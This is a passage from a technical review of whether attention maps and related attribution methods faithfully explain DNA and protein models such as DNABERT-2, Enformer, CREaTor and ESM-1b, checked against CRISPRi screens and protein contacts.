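DNABERT-2 splits DNA into non-overlapping tokens of varying length. Kurth and colleagues adapted AttnLRP, a form of LRP designed for attention, to this model. AttnLRP passes relevance to the queries and keys as well as the values.

DNABERT-2 has two features that needed new rules for assigning relevance. The model adds a term to each attention score that depends on the distance between the two tokens, and its feed-forward layers multiply the outputs of two branches. Kurth and colleagues split the relevance of a product equally between its factors. The query and key each receive half of the relevance of their product, which is treated separately from the distance term, and the two branches each receive half of the relevance of theirs.

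They trained DNABERT-2 on the same promoter dataset, with sequences of 251 letters, and on fruit fly enhancers with a median length of 2,142 letters. In both cases, much of the relevance fell on two special tokens: CLS, which represents the whole sequence, and SEP, which marks its end. As the input grew longer, the DNA's share shrank. They saw the same effect when they lengthened an example sentence for a language model.

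The high scores for CLS and SEP resemble an attention sink, but Kurth and colleagues measured propagated relevance, not raw attention weights. Their result therefore cannot show whether DNABERT-2's attention maps are faithful. It does show that a more elaborate method can also give its highest scores to tokens that explain nothing about a particular sequence, since CLS and SEP are the same in every input. The experiments do not establish whether the model uses these tokens or the propagation rules assign them relevance that belongs elsewhere.

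To make the DNA visible, they removed both tokens from the map and rescaled the remaining scores to lie between −1 and 1. Rescaling preserves the ranking of the DNA tokens but hides how little relevance they originally had, so a long sequence looks as fully explained as a short one.

The ranking that remained identified DNA that the model uses. Replacing the highest-ranked tokens with unknown tokens lowered the prediction, generally by more than in the same test on a convolutional network explained with LRP. Replacing up to 20% of the sequence, starting with the least relevant tokens, had little effect on the prediction.

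Agreement between the two networks was weaker on the longer sequences. Kurth and colleagues compared the networks' maps with a similarity score that runs from −1 for opposite maps to 1 for identical ones. The scores were mostly positive for promoters but close to zero for the fruit fly enhancers. The team partly expected this, because motifs take up less of a longer sequence and are harder to pick out from the background.

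The comparison does not isolate the effect of sequence length, because the two datasets also differ in species and task. DNABERT-2 classified 94% of the promoter sequences correctly but only 78% of the enhancer sequences, and Kurth and colleagues used a different convolutional network for each dataset. Two networks can also make the same prediction from different features, in which case their maps should differ even if both are faithful.

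On longer inputs, the special tokens received a growing share of the relevance in DNABERT-2's maps, but the relevance left for the DNA became more concentrated. The Gini index is 0 when every position has the same score and approaches 1 when a few positions have nearly all the relevance. It rose from 0.42 on promoters to 0.64 on enhancers for DNABERT-2's maps, and stayed at about 0.5 for the convolutional networks' maps.

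### Disagreement among the other methods

Comparing attention with LRP or gradients is informative only if those methods are reliable. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared five methods on DNABERT-2 and two other DNA models that they had trained to predict where five transcription factors bind. The methods included in silico mutagenesis, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but not attention or LRP.

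The methods often ranked the letters differently for the same prediction. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.37. Agreement on the top 20 letters was better, but even the closest pair, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, had only about 13 in common. A low correlation between attention and a single gradient score would therefore be weak evidence against attention.

Two of the transcription factors, SP1 and TBP, were deliberately hard cases. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model can do well by learning the region's composition instead of the motif. In one of the models, masking the letters each method ranked highest barely lowered the predictions for these two factors, and the highlighted regions rarely overlapped the real binding sites. For CTCF, which has a long, distinctive motif, the typical overlap was more than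 half.

The SP1 result makes it more likely that composition partly explains DNABERT's promoter results. When a prediction depends on composition, even methods that test the model directly can fail to find a few letters that matter. Attention performs poorly on such a task partly because highlighting any region is a poor way to explain the prediction.

### What the convolutions pass to attention

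In Enformer and similar models, attention operates on the output of convolutional layers instead of the DNA itself, so a large weight between two positions can indicate an interaction between motifs only if those positions represent recognisable motifs. In *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested what determines whether positions represent motifs. They inserted one to five binding sites, drawn from 12 known motifs, into random sequences of 200 letters and checked whether the filters in the first convolutional layer had learned those motifs.

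The amount of pooling after the first layer strongly affected what that layer's filters learned. With a pool of 24 positions, they learned whole motifs. Pooling on that scale discards the exact positions that later layers would need to join fragments, so the first layer has to detect each motif whole. With a pool of 4 and the standard ReLU activation, many filters learned only fragments, which later layers assembled. Replacing ReLU with an exponential function in the first layer increased the share of filters that matched an inserted motif.

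Prediction performance was similar across most of the designs, so one cannot tell from a good test score whether the filters have learned whole motifs or only fragments. If they have learned fragments, an attention layer may be joining two halves of one binding site. In that case, a biologist who read the attention weight between the halves as an interaction between two proteins would be wrong, even though the attention contributed to the prediction.

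Ghotra and colleagues tested gradient maps, not attention maps, and found that they separated inserted motifs from background better when the first layer had learned whole motifs. *Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics* evaluates attention on synthetic DNA and reports that attention maps for individual sequences are noisy and suggest many false interactions, whichever design the researchers chose. Its alternative, GLIFAC, tests for correlations in filter activity. Good convolutional design is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reading attention as motif interactions.

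*NucEL* (2025) introduces a DNA language model that reads single letters, and reports a more favourable result. The researchers placed two motifs in each sequence, separated by a random gap, and trained models to recognise which came first. Both motifs contained the same mix of letters, so the models could not use composition to determine the order. NucEL's attention, averaged over 100 sequences aligned at the motifs, was sharply concentrated on both.

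A version of the Nucleotide Transformer, an older DNA model, performed about as well on the task but had more diffuse attention. Both models must have used the two motifs to get the order right, but only one produced a clear attention map. Computing the averages also required knowing where the motifs were, and a biologist looking at an unfamiliar sequence does not know that.

### Attention that matches known biology

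Many published maps have had much less scrutiny. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers on interpretable machine learning, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. They found that 86% of the papers used only one explanation method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and under 3% tested the explanations with laboratory experiments. The papers on AttentiveChrome and DeepGRN, two early attention models, went further than most by comparing attention with measurements across many genes or binding sites.

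AttentiveChrome predicts whether a gene's expression is above or below the median in a given cell type. Its input is the strength of five histone marks, chemical changes to the proteins that DNA winds around, rather than the DNA letters themselves. Singh, Lanchantin and colleagues (2017), in *Attend and Predict*, measured each mark in 100 bins of 100 letters around the transcription start site. A recurrent network processes each mark, then one attention layer weights the bins and a second weights the marks. The full model had a mean AUROC of 0.81 over 56 cell types, compared with 0.80 for an earlier convolutional network.

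Singh and colleagues checked the bin weights against a sixth mark, H3K27ac, which indicates active DNA and was never part of the model's input. For three cell types, they averaged the attention on a promoter mark over the genes that the model predicted to be active, then compared this profile with the average H3K27ac signal. The correlations were 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.18, −0.14 and 0.22 for a gradient map of the earlier convolutional network.

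The high correlations show that attention, on average, follows a real biological signal that was absent from the training data, but not that the weights are faithful. Both profiles are concentrated near the start site, so a fixed preference for the middle of the input could produce much of the agreement. The comparison with gradients changes both the model and the explanation method. The recurrent network can also mix information between bins before attention weights them.

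Singh and colleagues checked the weights on whole marks for one gene, PAX5, which is off in stem cells and on in a type of blood cell. From the stem cells to the blood cells, the weight on a repressive mark fell and the weight on the promoter mark rose, as expected from earlier laboratory research. They did not alter highly weighted bins or marks to see whether the prediction changed.

DeepGRN predicts whether a transcription factor binds to a 200-letter stretch of DNA. It takes in 1,000 letters around that stretch and measurements of how open the DNA is, and processes them with convolutional and recurrent layers before applying attention. In *DeepGRN*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2021) report that adding attention improved AUPRC for 11 of 13 combinations of transcription factor and cell type. Better predictions justify including an attention layer, but they don't show whether its weights explain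 the predictions.

Chen, Hou and colleagues compared the attention weights with laboratory measurements of binding in the same regions. The correlation was positive for every combination, and in selected regions the attention peak shifted when the binding peak did. This is better evidence than an average profile, because a fixed preference for the centre could not produce such shifts. Attention weights also agreed more closely between the two strands of DNA than gradient scores did, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.78 respectively. Such agreement is desirable, but it does not show that a map is correct.

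They also tried to rule out that high attention weights simply marked open DNA. They selected bound regions without a strong peak in openness, extracted the 20 letters around the highest attention weight in each, and searched these sequences for known motifs. They found the expected motif for two transcription factors, CTCF and FOXA1. For these factors, attention evidently contains information about the sequence, but the search does not test whether changing the motif would change the prediction.

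The DeepGRN paper includes a perturbation test, but on whole types of input. Setting all the openness measurements to zero lowered AUPRC by an average of 0.36, and removing the DNA sequence lowered it by 0.21. These results show that the model uses both inputs, but not whether it uses the positions with high attention.

Researchers still extract motifs from DNABERT's attention. *DeepVRegulome* (2025) combines attention heatmaps with a test for patterns that are unusually common in the sequences of interest, then compares the results with a database of known motifs. About 72% of the models that had a counterpart in the database produced the expected motif. But a pattern common in bound sequences can pass that test whether or not the model relies on it, so these matches are better evidence that the motifs are real than that the attention maps show what the model uses.

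## Tests on distant enhancers and gene expression

Enformer has to find distant enhancers, unlike a classifier that reads only a few hundred bases. CRISPRi screens in K562 cells provide thousands of enhancer–gene pairs for testing its attention maps. A pair counts as validated if silencing the enhancer significantly changed the gene's expression, and a useful score should rank validated pairs above the rest.

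### Enformer's scores against the CRISPRi screens

Avsec and colleagues ranked the pairs by attention, gradient × input and perturbation, and computed the AUPRC of each ranking separately for several ranges of distance. One screen had about ten unvalidated pairs for every validated one and the other had about four, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.09 in the first and 0.20 in the second.

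They compared these scores with two alternatives. One is Basenji2, an earlier convolutional network that reaches only 20 kilobases from the start site. The other is a formula that needs no neural network and divides the strength of H3K27ac, a histone mark of active DNA, at the candidate enhancer by the distance to the gene. This approximates the activity-by-contact (ABC) score, which uses measurements of how often the enhancer and gene touch.

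At almost all distances, Enformer's scores ranked the enhancer–gene pairs better than Basenji2's scores or chance did. They did about as well as the ABC score and sometimes better, although Enformer takes only DNA sequence as input and the ABC score uses measurements from the cells. Enformer was not trained on labelled enhancer–gene pairs, so this is a good result for all three of its scores, including attention.

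Attention was also at a disadvantage because scores computed for K562 ranked the pairs better than scores pooled over cell types, and Enformer's attention weights, which all tracks share, cannot be specific to K562. Only 638 of the 5,313 human tracks measure gene activity; the others measure protein binding, histone marks and how open the DNA is. The start site may attend to a distant stretch of DNA because that stretch helps predict one of these other tracks, and the peak would still appear in a map drawn under the K562 activity track.

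Enformer's attention maps, averaged over domain boundaries, also match known biology. The model paid more attention to the boundaries than to random positions, and positions on one side of a boundary attended less to positions on the other. Avsec and colleagues found that CTCF motifs at the boundaries had both positive and negative contribution scores, which supports the view that the model uses these sites.

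The CRISPRi benchmark tests biological relevance using only the ranking of enhancer-gene pairs. Suppose that altering any validated enhancer lowered Enformer's prediction by 3% and altering any other candidate lowered it by 1%. The AUPRC would be a perfect 1, even though the network hardly used any of them. To find out whether a distant peak explains a prediction, we need to know how much altering it changes that prediction.

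### How much distant DNA changes the prediction

In *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur measured how much distant sequence contributes to Enformer's predictions. They masked everything outside a window around the start site, gradually widened the window, and compared the predictions with gene expression in human tissues. A window of 1,001 letters, about 0.5% of the input, gave about two-thirds of the explained variance that Enformer achieves with the full sequence. Widening the window to about 40 kilobases improved the predictions substantially, but the outer two-thirds of the input added only about 1% of the total explained variance.

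This is partly because most strong regulators lie close to their gene. But the outer two-thirds still contain about a quarter of the validated enhancers and a fifth of the known genetic variants associated with expression. A network that used distant enhancers correctly should improve more when its input includes them.

The masking test uses explained variance, which measures accuracy across many genes, so it could miss distant DNA that changes individual predictions without making them more accurate overall. Karollus and colleagues therefore also tested single enhancers. They shuffled the 2,000 letters around each enhancer from the CRISPRi screens, repeated this 25 times, and averaged the change in predicted expression.

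Silencing the median validated enhancer changed expression by about 20% in the cells, but shuffling it changed Enformer's prediction by only about 4%. The predicted effect fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, and at 10 kilobases it was about 2% in one screen and 5% in the other. The measured effects of validated enhancers did not fall this way. For about 60% of the 385 genes with a validated enhancer, no tested candidate, validated or not, changed the prediction by more than 10%.

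Given these numbers, a distant attention peak can mark a region that the model hardly uses. If we set the tolerance for relevance at 10% of the prediction, every tested candidate at those genes, about 230 in all, is irrelevant to Enformer when altered alone. A peak over any of them would be unfaithful at that tolerance, even if the candidate is a real enhancer. At a tolerance of 1%, many of the same peaks would count as faithful. Karollus and colleagues did not examine attention, so their results do not show how many of these genes have such a peak.

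In the HNRNPA1 map, gradient scores also highlighted enhancers more than 20 kilobases away, so two methods indicate that the network responds to them. But both scores sum positive amounts over a window. If some letters in an enhancer raise the prediction and others lower it, the absolute gradients still sum to a large score, while replacing the whole enhancer may have little net effect.

Enformer underestimated the effects of enhancers even at short range, so distance is not the only reason for the weak effects. Karollus and colleagues also used data from a laboratory assay that combined 1,000 promoter fragments with 1,000 enhancer fragments, placed very close together on plasmids, small rings of DNA that researchers put into cells. Promoters explained 54% of the variation in measured log expression but 90% of the variation in Enformer's predictions. Predicted and measured strengths correlated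 at 0.81 for promoters and 0.137 for enhancers. Enformer's training data included no plasmids, which may account for some of the discrepancy.

In the predictions for this assay, the choice of enhancer mattered only for promoters of intermediate strength. Strong promoters seemed to override any enhancer paired with them, which did not happen in the laboratory data. A distant peak is therefore most suspect at a gene whose promoter Enformer predicts to be strong.

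Promoter strength also complicates comparisons between attention and perturbation. Avsec and colleagues scored each perturbation by the absolute change in the prediction, which is larger for highly expressed genes. The screens also detect more enhancers for those genes because they have more statistical power there. Karollus and colleagues found that absolute changes ranked the pairs slightly better than percentage changes, and they consider this performance somewhat inflated. Attention doesn't have this advantage because the start site's attention weights add up to 1 regardless of the gene's activity.

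Performance dropped considerably when Avsec and colleagues trained versions of Enformer with attention limited to Basenji2's receptive field, which seems to conflict with these findings. The results may be compatible, because training with a wide window could improve a network's predictions from nearby DNA. Karollus and colleagues found that Enformer outperformed Basenji2 even when given only the same 40 kilobases, and they doubt that the wide window is the main reason for its accuracy.

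### Reading more DNA

Newer networks take longer inputs. Borzoi, a successor to Enformer, reads about 524,000 letters of DNA, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome reads about a million. AlphaGenome's developers report that it identifies CRISPRi-validated enhancers better than Borzoi does, especially beyond 10 kilobases, but they still consider enhancers more than 100 kilobases away a challenge. Both teams explain predictions mainly with gradients and in silico mutagenesis, so their progress on distant enhancers is not evidence for or against attention maps.

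*Modeling nascent transcription from chromatin landscape and structure with CLASTER* (Pielies Avellí, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2026) also describes distant enhancer variants as a continuing difficulty for leading models. A longer input lets a network use distant DNA, but Enformer's results show that the network may still make little use of it.

Honig, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range gene expression prediction with token alignment of large language model*, do treat attention as evidence of distant effects. Their model, GTA, divides up to a million letters into 251 bins of 4,096 letters. An existing network describes each bin with 33 numbers, which measure features such as promoter activity or resemblance to the enhancers of immune cells. To convert these numbers into vectors that the language model Llama 3 can process, a cross-attention step compares each bin with 100 text prototypes,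 which are mixtures of Llama 3's word vectors. An output layer then selects 25 of the processed bins and predicts the gene's expression.

For the gene that GTA predicted best, three of the five bins with the highest cross-attention were far from the start site. Honig and colleagues take this as evidence that the cross-attention step learns to model long-range effects. For the gene it predicted worst, the ends of the input received more attention than the start site, and they suggest that the model was attending to the wrong areas.

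The formula for this step does not support either reading. The bins supply the queries and the text prototypes supply the keys and values, so each bin's weights over the 100 prototypes sum to 1. These weights depend only on the bin's own 33 numbers, so an identical bin would have the same weights beside the start site, 500,000 letters away, or in the input for another gene. A high weight therefore shows that the bin matches a prototype. Bins exchange information only later, inside the language model.

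The language model has its own bias, because each position can read only from earlier ones. The start site is in the middle of the input, so its bin can collect information from only one side of the gene. Honig and colleagues expected the output layer to select early bins less often, and they acknowledge this as a potential limitation because regulatory signals can act in both directions. The output layer selected the start-site bin most often, but for only about half the genes. This bias affects which output bins are selected, not the cross-attention scores. A selected bin does not reliably identify important DNA, because it may carry information from any earlier bin.

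GTA's accuracy at different input lengths is more informative about distant effects. The rank correlation between predicted and measured expression was 0.626 with about 200,000 letters, 0.617 with 400,000, 0.608 with 600,000, 0.623 with 800,000 and 0.653 with a million, each with a margin of error of about 0.025. Making the input five times longer raised the correlation by 0.027, about the size of the margin, and the intermediate lengths didn't raise it, so any benefit GTA gets from distant DNA is small.

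### Attention over a list of candidate enhancers

The best evidence for attention comes from a network that leaves out most of the DNA between regulatory elements. *CREaTor* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2023) uses 200 candidate regulatory elements on each side of a gene, taken from an existing catalogue for the cell type. One transformer converts each element's letters and chromatin measurements into a vector. In a second transformer, a token representing the gene attends to the elements, and the model predicts expression from the result. Each attention weight from the gene therefore corresponds to a single candidate element, which can be up to 2 million letters away.

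Li and colleagues trained CREaTor on 19 tissues and cell lines and tested it on K562 cells, which were not in the training data. They used three CRISPR studies to check its attention scores on 1,859 candidate enhancers linked to 328 genes. The scores separated true enhancer-gene pairs from false ones with an AUROC of 0.834 and an AUPRC of 0.620. They did better than distance alone, H3K27ac divided by distance, and Enformer, although Li and colleagues left out Enformer's K562-specific scores to imitate a test on a new cell type.

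In one of the screens, CREaTor's attention also correlated weakly with the size of an enhancer's effect. The rank correlation between attention and the measured change in expression was −0.269. It was negative, as expected, because silencing a stronger enhancer lowers expression more.

CREaTor seems to use distant elements. Its predictions of expression improved as Li and colleagues widened the range of elements available in training from 2,000 to a million letters on either side of the gene. Its attention patterns also showed less interaction across the domain boundaries of K562 cells, but not across boundaries found only in another cell line. A fixed preference for certain distances could not produce that difference.

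These results show that attention can locate distant enhancers in the cell, but not that CREaTor's prediction depends on each enhancer in proportion to its weight, since the CRISPR benchmark measures the cell's response and not the model's. The elements also attend to one another, so after the first layer each element's representation can include information from the others.

CREaTor's design offers a further reason for caution. The gene token starts as the same vector for every gene, and the attention formula adds a learned term for distance. In the first layer, a head's weight on element j is therefore proportional to

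exp(a_j) × exp(θ(d_j))

where a_j is a score that depends only on the element, d_j is its distance from the gene, and θ is the learned distance term. This has the same form as the ABC score, with one factor for the element's activity and another for its distance. The first layer's attention could thus rank enhancers well because it resembles a formula that already works, whether or not the later layers make much use of it. In later layers, the gene token contains information about its surroundings, so the weights can also depend on context.

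ScPGE, from *A scalable computational framework for predicting gene expression from candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026), also predicts expression from separate candidate elements, but adds transcription factor motifs and chromatin loop measurements to the input. For JUNB, one figure compares the elements selected by ScPGE's attention with those selected by perturbing the same model. This is closer to a test of faithfulness than CREaTor's benchmark, because the attention and perturbation scores come from the same network and are for the same gene.

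However, the figure compares each set of elements with those that laboratory experiments had validated. A test of faithfulness would instead compare the two scores with each other across many genes, since agreement at JUNB alone is little evidence of how often they agree.

*Central Dogma Transformer II* describes a network trained on a CRISPRi screen of 60,505 K562 cells. The network's attention maps recovered known regulatory elements, including CTCF sites, and its gradients recovered the same regulatory relationships. This agreement between attention and gradients is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with known biology alone. Training on data from silenced DNA may also have helped the network learn which regions matter. The comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

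### What distance alone can predict

Validated enhancers tend to lie near their genes, so a score that favours nearby candidates will rank many pairs correctly. Pielies Avellí and colleagues measured how well distance alone ranks them. Their network, CLASTER, predicts newly made RNA from chromatin measurements across a million letters of DNA, without reading the sequence. To compare it with CRISPRi data, they retrained it on K562 cells to predict mature RNA and, separately, the binding of RNA polymerase II, the protein that copies genes into RNA. They then replaced the chromatin measurements at each active enhancer with those of silent DNA and recorded how much the predictions changed.

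| Score for an enhancer–gene pair | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Distance alone | 0.485 |
| Change in predicted polymerase binding | 0.258 |
| Change in predicted RNA | 0.241 |
| Random ranking | 0.164 |

An attention map whose weights depended only on distance would match the score in the first row, whatever the DNA contained. Enformer and CREaTor both include distance in their attention formulas, so a high AUPRC for an attention map from either model is hard to interpret without the AUPRC for distance alone on the same pairs. CREaTor's 0.620 cannot be compared with the 0.485 in this table because they come from different benchmarks.

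The table also shows that an explanation can score well against CRISPRi data without being faithful to the model. Perturbation scores measure what CLASTER's predictions depend on, yet they ranked the pairs far worse than distance did. Mixing distance into the scores would probably improve the ranking but make the scores describe the model less accurately.

Li and colleagues made a similar adjustment to CREaTor's attention scores. Dividing them by the base-10 logarithm of distance raised the AUPRC from 0.620 to 0.667. The correction is mild, since the divisor grows only from 4 at 10,000 letters to 6 at a million, but the improvement shows that the original scores missed some of the information that distance gives about the pairs. The adjusted scores are a better guide to enhancers in the cell, but not to how CREaTor works, because the model never performed the division.

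Comparing pairs at similar distances removes most of this advantage. Avsec and colleagues did this with the CRISPRi pairs, and Enformer's scores still performed better than chance at almost all distances, so distance alone does not explain the result. But H3K27ac signal divided by distance did about as well. Enformer's scores may therefore reflect little more than which candidates look like active enhancers and how far they are from the gene. Neither establishes that an enhancer acts on a particular gene.

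CREaTor's result is better supported. Its attention outperformed distance at different ranges in the CRISPR data. Li and colleagues also tested it on 6.1 million element–gene pairs from ChIA-PET, a laboratory method that detects physical contact between stretches of DNA. They scored each gene and distance range separately, and CREaTor had the highest median AUROC and AUPRC in every range, with a particularly clear lead at long distances. Distance can explain little of this lead. However, contact does not prove that an element affects the gene.

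Researchers who mainly want to find enhancers can include distance explicitly in their model. ENCODE-rE2G, from *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions*, is a logistic regression classifier trained on CRISPR results. Its inputs include how open the DNA is, how often the candidate enhancer and the gene touch, the ABC score and the distance between them. Because distance is a separate input, its contribution is easier to examine than in an attention weight that combines distance with content.

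### When attention layers add nothing

Pielies Avellí and colleagues also trained CLASTER on data from mouse stem cells with and without two attention layers after its convolutions, which tests whether the network needs attention to predict expression. The correlation between predicted and measured RNA was 0.881 with the attention layers and 0.885 without them. A map of those layers would here explain a part of the network that its accuracy does not depend on. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded two news datasets from their tests for much the same reason.

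Other measurements suggest that CLASTER relies on nearby DNA. Integrated gradients fell below 20% of their peak within 5 to 10 kilobases of the predicted position and were almost negligible beyond 50 kilobases. Reducing the input from a million letters to 20,000 left performance about the same. When the researchers silenced active enhancers on one chromosome in the model, the nearest gene was the most affected in 67% of cases.

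Pielies Avellí and colleagues argue that this reflects the biology, because distant interactions are rarer and weaker, so training rewards a network little for learning them. Karollus and colleagues attribute it more to a failure of the models. Sequences that look like enhancers are about equally common at every distance from a gene, but fewer of the distant ones act on it, and a network may learn to discount them all. The large measured effects of some distant enhancers favour this second explanation for Enformer. Under either explanation, a distant attention peak is weak evidence that the prediction depends on the DNA at that position.

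The CLASTER result does not apply to every network. CLASTER's final layers could already combine distant features, and Pielies Avellí and colleagues suggest that attention might help if it were placed earlier in the network. In Enformer, attention layers outperformed convolutions at every model size that Avsec and colleagues tested. CLASTER also takes chromatin measurements as input, and these may already contain much of the information that a DNA model has to infer from distant sequence.

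Predicting how a chromosome folds depends much more directly on distant DNA, since the task is to predict contacts between places far apart. On this task, C.Origami's attention scores were more stable than its gradient scores, but Tan and colleagues still used their deletion test to screen leukaemia cells and normal T cells for elements and proteins that shape the folding. Their choice does not prove that the attention maps were unfaithful, but it does separate using a score to find places of interest from using one to measure their effect.

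### Moving an enhancer along the DNA

To find out whether attention misleads more over long distances, researchers would need to move the same enhancer to different distances from a gene and compare the attention it receives at each distance with the effect of altering it. Comparing different enhancers would not isolate the effect of distance, because they also differ in strength and surroundings.

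Karollus and colleagues did the perturbation half of this experiment. They took 505 validated enhancers at least 3 kilobases from their gene, cut each one out of Enformer's input, and reinserted it at 20 distances from 3 to 96 kilobases. At each distance, they shuffled the enhancer and measured the change in predicted expression. The median effect was 16% at 3 kilobases, 10% at 10 kilobases and about 1% at the outer edge of the input.

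No published study appears to have recorded the attention on an enhancer as the enhancer is moved. If its attention weight also fell to about a sixteenth between 3 kilobases and the outer edge, a distant peak would be about as reliable as a nearby one. If the weight fell only by half, the map would exaggerate the enhancer's importance at the edge about eightfold relative to 3 kilobases. The distance term in Enformer's attention formula could produce either result, since training does not require the weight to fall at the same rate as the effect.

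## Attention and distant contacts in proteins

Proteins provide the strongest evidence that attention can find distant relations. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape, so two amino acids hundreds of positions apart in the chain can end up side by side. Such a pair is called a contact. Protein structures measured in the laboratory show which pairs touch, so researchers can check attention against much more complete data than CRISPRi screens provide for enhancers.

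The tests use protein language models, which are usually trained to predict hidden amino acids in a sequence from the rest, without any information about structure. Contacts help with this task because when one amino acid mutates, another that touches it often has to mutate to compensate, which leaves a statistical trace across related proteins.

### Strong attention on contacts

In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Vig, Madani and colleagues examined the attention heads of five protein language models. They counted two amino acids as a contact if they lay within 8 angstroms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein and at least six positions apart in the chain. For each head, they calculated the share of attention weights above 0.3 that linked two amino acids in contact.

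Only 1.3% of all amino acid pairs in the data were contacts, meaning that the two amino acids touch. In the best head of each model, contacts made up between 44.5% and 63.2% of the pairs with high attention. These heads were in the deepest layers, where information from different positions has had the most opportunity to mix. This mixing evidently hadn't moved the heads' attention peaks far from the contacts.

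The score counts only strong weights, so it doesn't show how many of a protein's contacts a head finds. It also gives little information about distance, because it combines distant contacts with those only six positions apart.

### Combining heads into a contact map

In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) tested distant contacts separately. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 650 million parameters and 660 attention heads. They defined long-range contacts as those at least 24 positions apart. For a protein of L amino acids, they ranked all pairs at that range, took the top L, and calculated the precision, which is the share that were true contacts.

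They did not rank pairs by the original weights. They first made each head's matrix symmetric, so that a pair has one score instead of one for each direction. Then they applied the average product correction, which lowers the score of positions that receive high scores with everything. If m_ij is the score of a pair, m_i and m_j are the average scores of the two positions, and m is the average over the whole matrix, the corrected score is

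m_ij − (m_i × m_j)/m

Suppose m is 0.1. A pair with a score of 0.30 whose positions average 0.20 and 0.15 gets a corrected score of 0. A pair with a score of 0.15 whose positions average 0.08 and 0.10 gets 0.07, so it now ranks higher. The correction therefore removes much of the effect of an attention sink, which an ordinary attention map would still show.

Finally, Rao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that gives each head a weight and sets most weights to zero. They trained it on 20 proteins with known structures, which left 102 of the 660 heads with nonzero weights. They tested it on 14,842 other proteins and compared it with Gremlin, an established method that fits a separate statistical model to each protein's evolutionary relatives.

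| Method | Precision of the top L long-range pairs |
|---|---|
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, average of the top 5 heads | 35.0% |
| ESM-1b, average of the top 10 heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, regression on 1 known structure | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression on 20 known structures | 41.1% |
| ESM-1b, regression on Gremlin's predictions, no known structures | 39.9% |
| Gremlin, given ESM-1b's training sequences | 31.3% |
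| Gremlin, given a larger set of sequences | 39.3% |

For a protein of 300 amino acids, a precision of 41.1% means that about 123 of the 300 predicted pairs are true contacts. Precision for the top L/5 pairs was 66.1%, so about 40 of the 60 highest-ranked pairs would be true contacts.

The regression performed nearly as well when it was trained on Gremlin's predictions instead of known structures. A single structure was sometimes enough, but the result then depended heavily on which protein the researchers chose. Across 100 regressions, the standard deviation of the precision was 8.9 percentage points with one training protein and 0.3 with 20. Rao and colleagues conclude that the model learns the contacts during its original training and that the regression only extracts them. The evidence supports this, because 20 proteins are far too few to teach a regression how proteins fold.

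Selecting heads matters more. The regression gave 558 heads no weight, whereas a plain average would include them. One head had a strong positive correlation with contacts between near neighbours but a negative correlation with long-range contacts. A regression can use that head by treating strong attention as evidence against a distant contact, but someone reading its attention map would take strong attention as evidence for one.

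In Rao and colleagues' tests, the unweighted average of the top heads did slightly worse than the fitted regression for ESM-1b, at 38.5% against 41.1%. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) states that the average did better, but it beat only the regressions on other models.

Both early studies examined the protein model TapeBert, with very different results. Vig and colleagues found a head with 44.7% of its strong attention on contacts. When Rao and colleagues fitted their regression to the same model, which they call TAPE, only 11.2% of its top L long-range pairs were contacts. Both figures can be correct because a head may give large weights to only a few pairs, many of them contacts, without including enough distant pairs to fill the list. An impressive example map is therefore weak evidence that a model has found most of the distant contacts.

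### Distance along the chain

ESM-1b's precision for the top L pairs was 21.6% for contacts 6 to 11 positions apart, 26.2% for those 12 to 23 positions apart, and 41.1% at long range. The contacts themselves probably account for this increase, rather than attention working better over longer distances, because Gremlin, which has no attention, showed a similar rise (17.2%, 21.1% and 39.3%). But if distance alone made attention fail, precision should have fallen at long range.

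Rao and colleagues also inserted runs of the amino acid alanine into 1,000 protein sequences. ESM-1b's contact precision did not fall significantly with up to 64 extra alanines in the middle of a sequence, or up to 256 at either end. An insertion in the middle moves the two halves of the chain further apart in the sequence, but the contacts to be predicted stay the same. Karollus and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they moved enhancers along Enformer's input, but they measured how much an enhancer affected the prediction, whereas the alanine test measures whether attention still identifies the contacts.

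Most of ESM-1b's false positives were one to four positions from a true contact. In one example with errors further away, two copies of the protein bind to each other in the cell, and the positions predicted to touch do so between the copies. If relay positions carried much of the information these heads use, we would expect more of the errors to lie far from any contact.

Differences in training may explain why attention finds distant partners more reliably in proteins than in DNA. Almost any hidden amino acid can be easier to predict with information about what it touches, so training rewards a protein model for attending to contacts. Rao and colleagues found that contact precision rose steadily as a model became better at predicting amino acids. Enformer gains little accuracy from distant DNA, so its training does less to reward matching distant enhancers to their genes.

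Attention does not reveal contacts in every protein model. Thorstenson tested ProGen2-xlarge, a 6.4-billion-parameter model in which each position can attend only to earlier ones. Across 200 proteins, the top L/2 long-range pairs from its best head had a precision of 19.3%, compared with 67.8% for the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, a successor to ESM-1b. A method based on mutations found even fewer contacts in ProGen2, so the low precision is probably not specific to attention maps. The two models also differ in training data and architecture, so Thorstenson does not attribute the result to the direction of attention alone.

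### Decoding a structure is not explaining a prediction

The experiments above show that long-range contacts are decodable from the attention weights, meaning that a fixed rule can recover them, but the experiments do not test whether the maps are faithful.

Contacts could be decodable from a head's attention weights even if the value vectors it reads are close to zero and it therefore passes on almost nothing. Vig and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe their analyses as purely associative and do not claim to explain the models' predictions.

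A contact map also serves a different purpose from an explanation. Explaining why a model predicts leucine at position 80 requires knowing which changes elsewhere in the chain would lower the probability of leucine there. The contact map combines both directions of each pair, so it no longer shows whether position 80 attends to position 200 or the reverse. It also weights attention heads by how well they match known structures, and these weights need not match how much each head affects the model's prediction.

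### The categorical Jacobian

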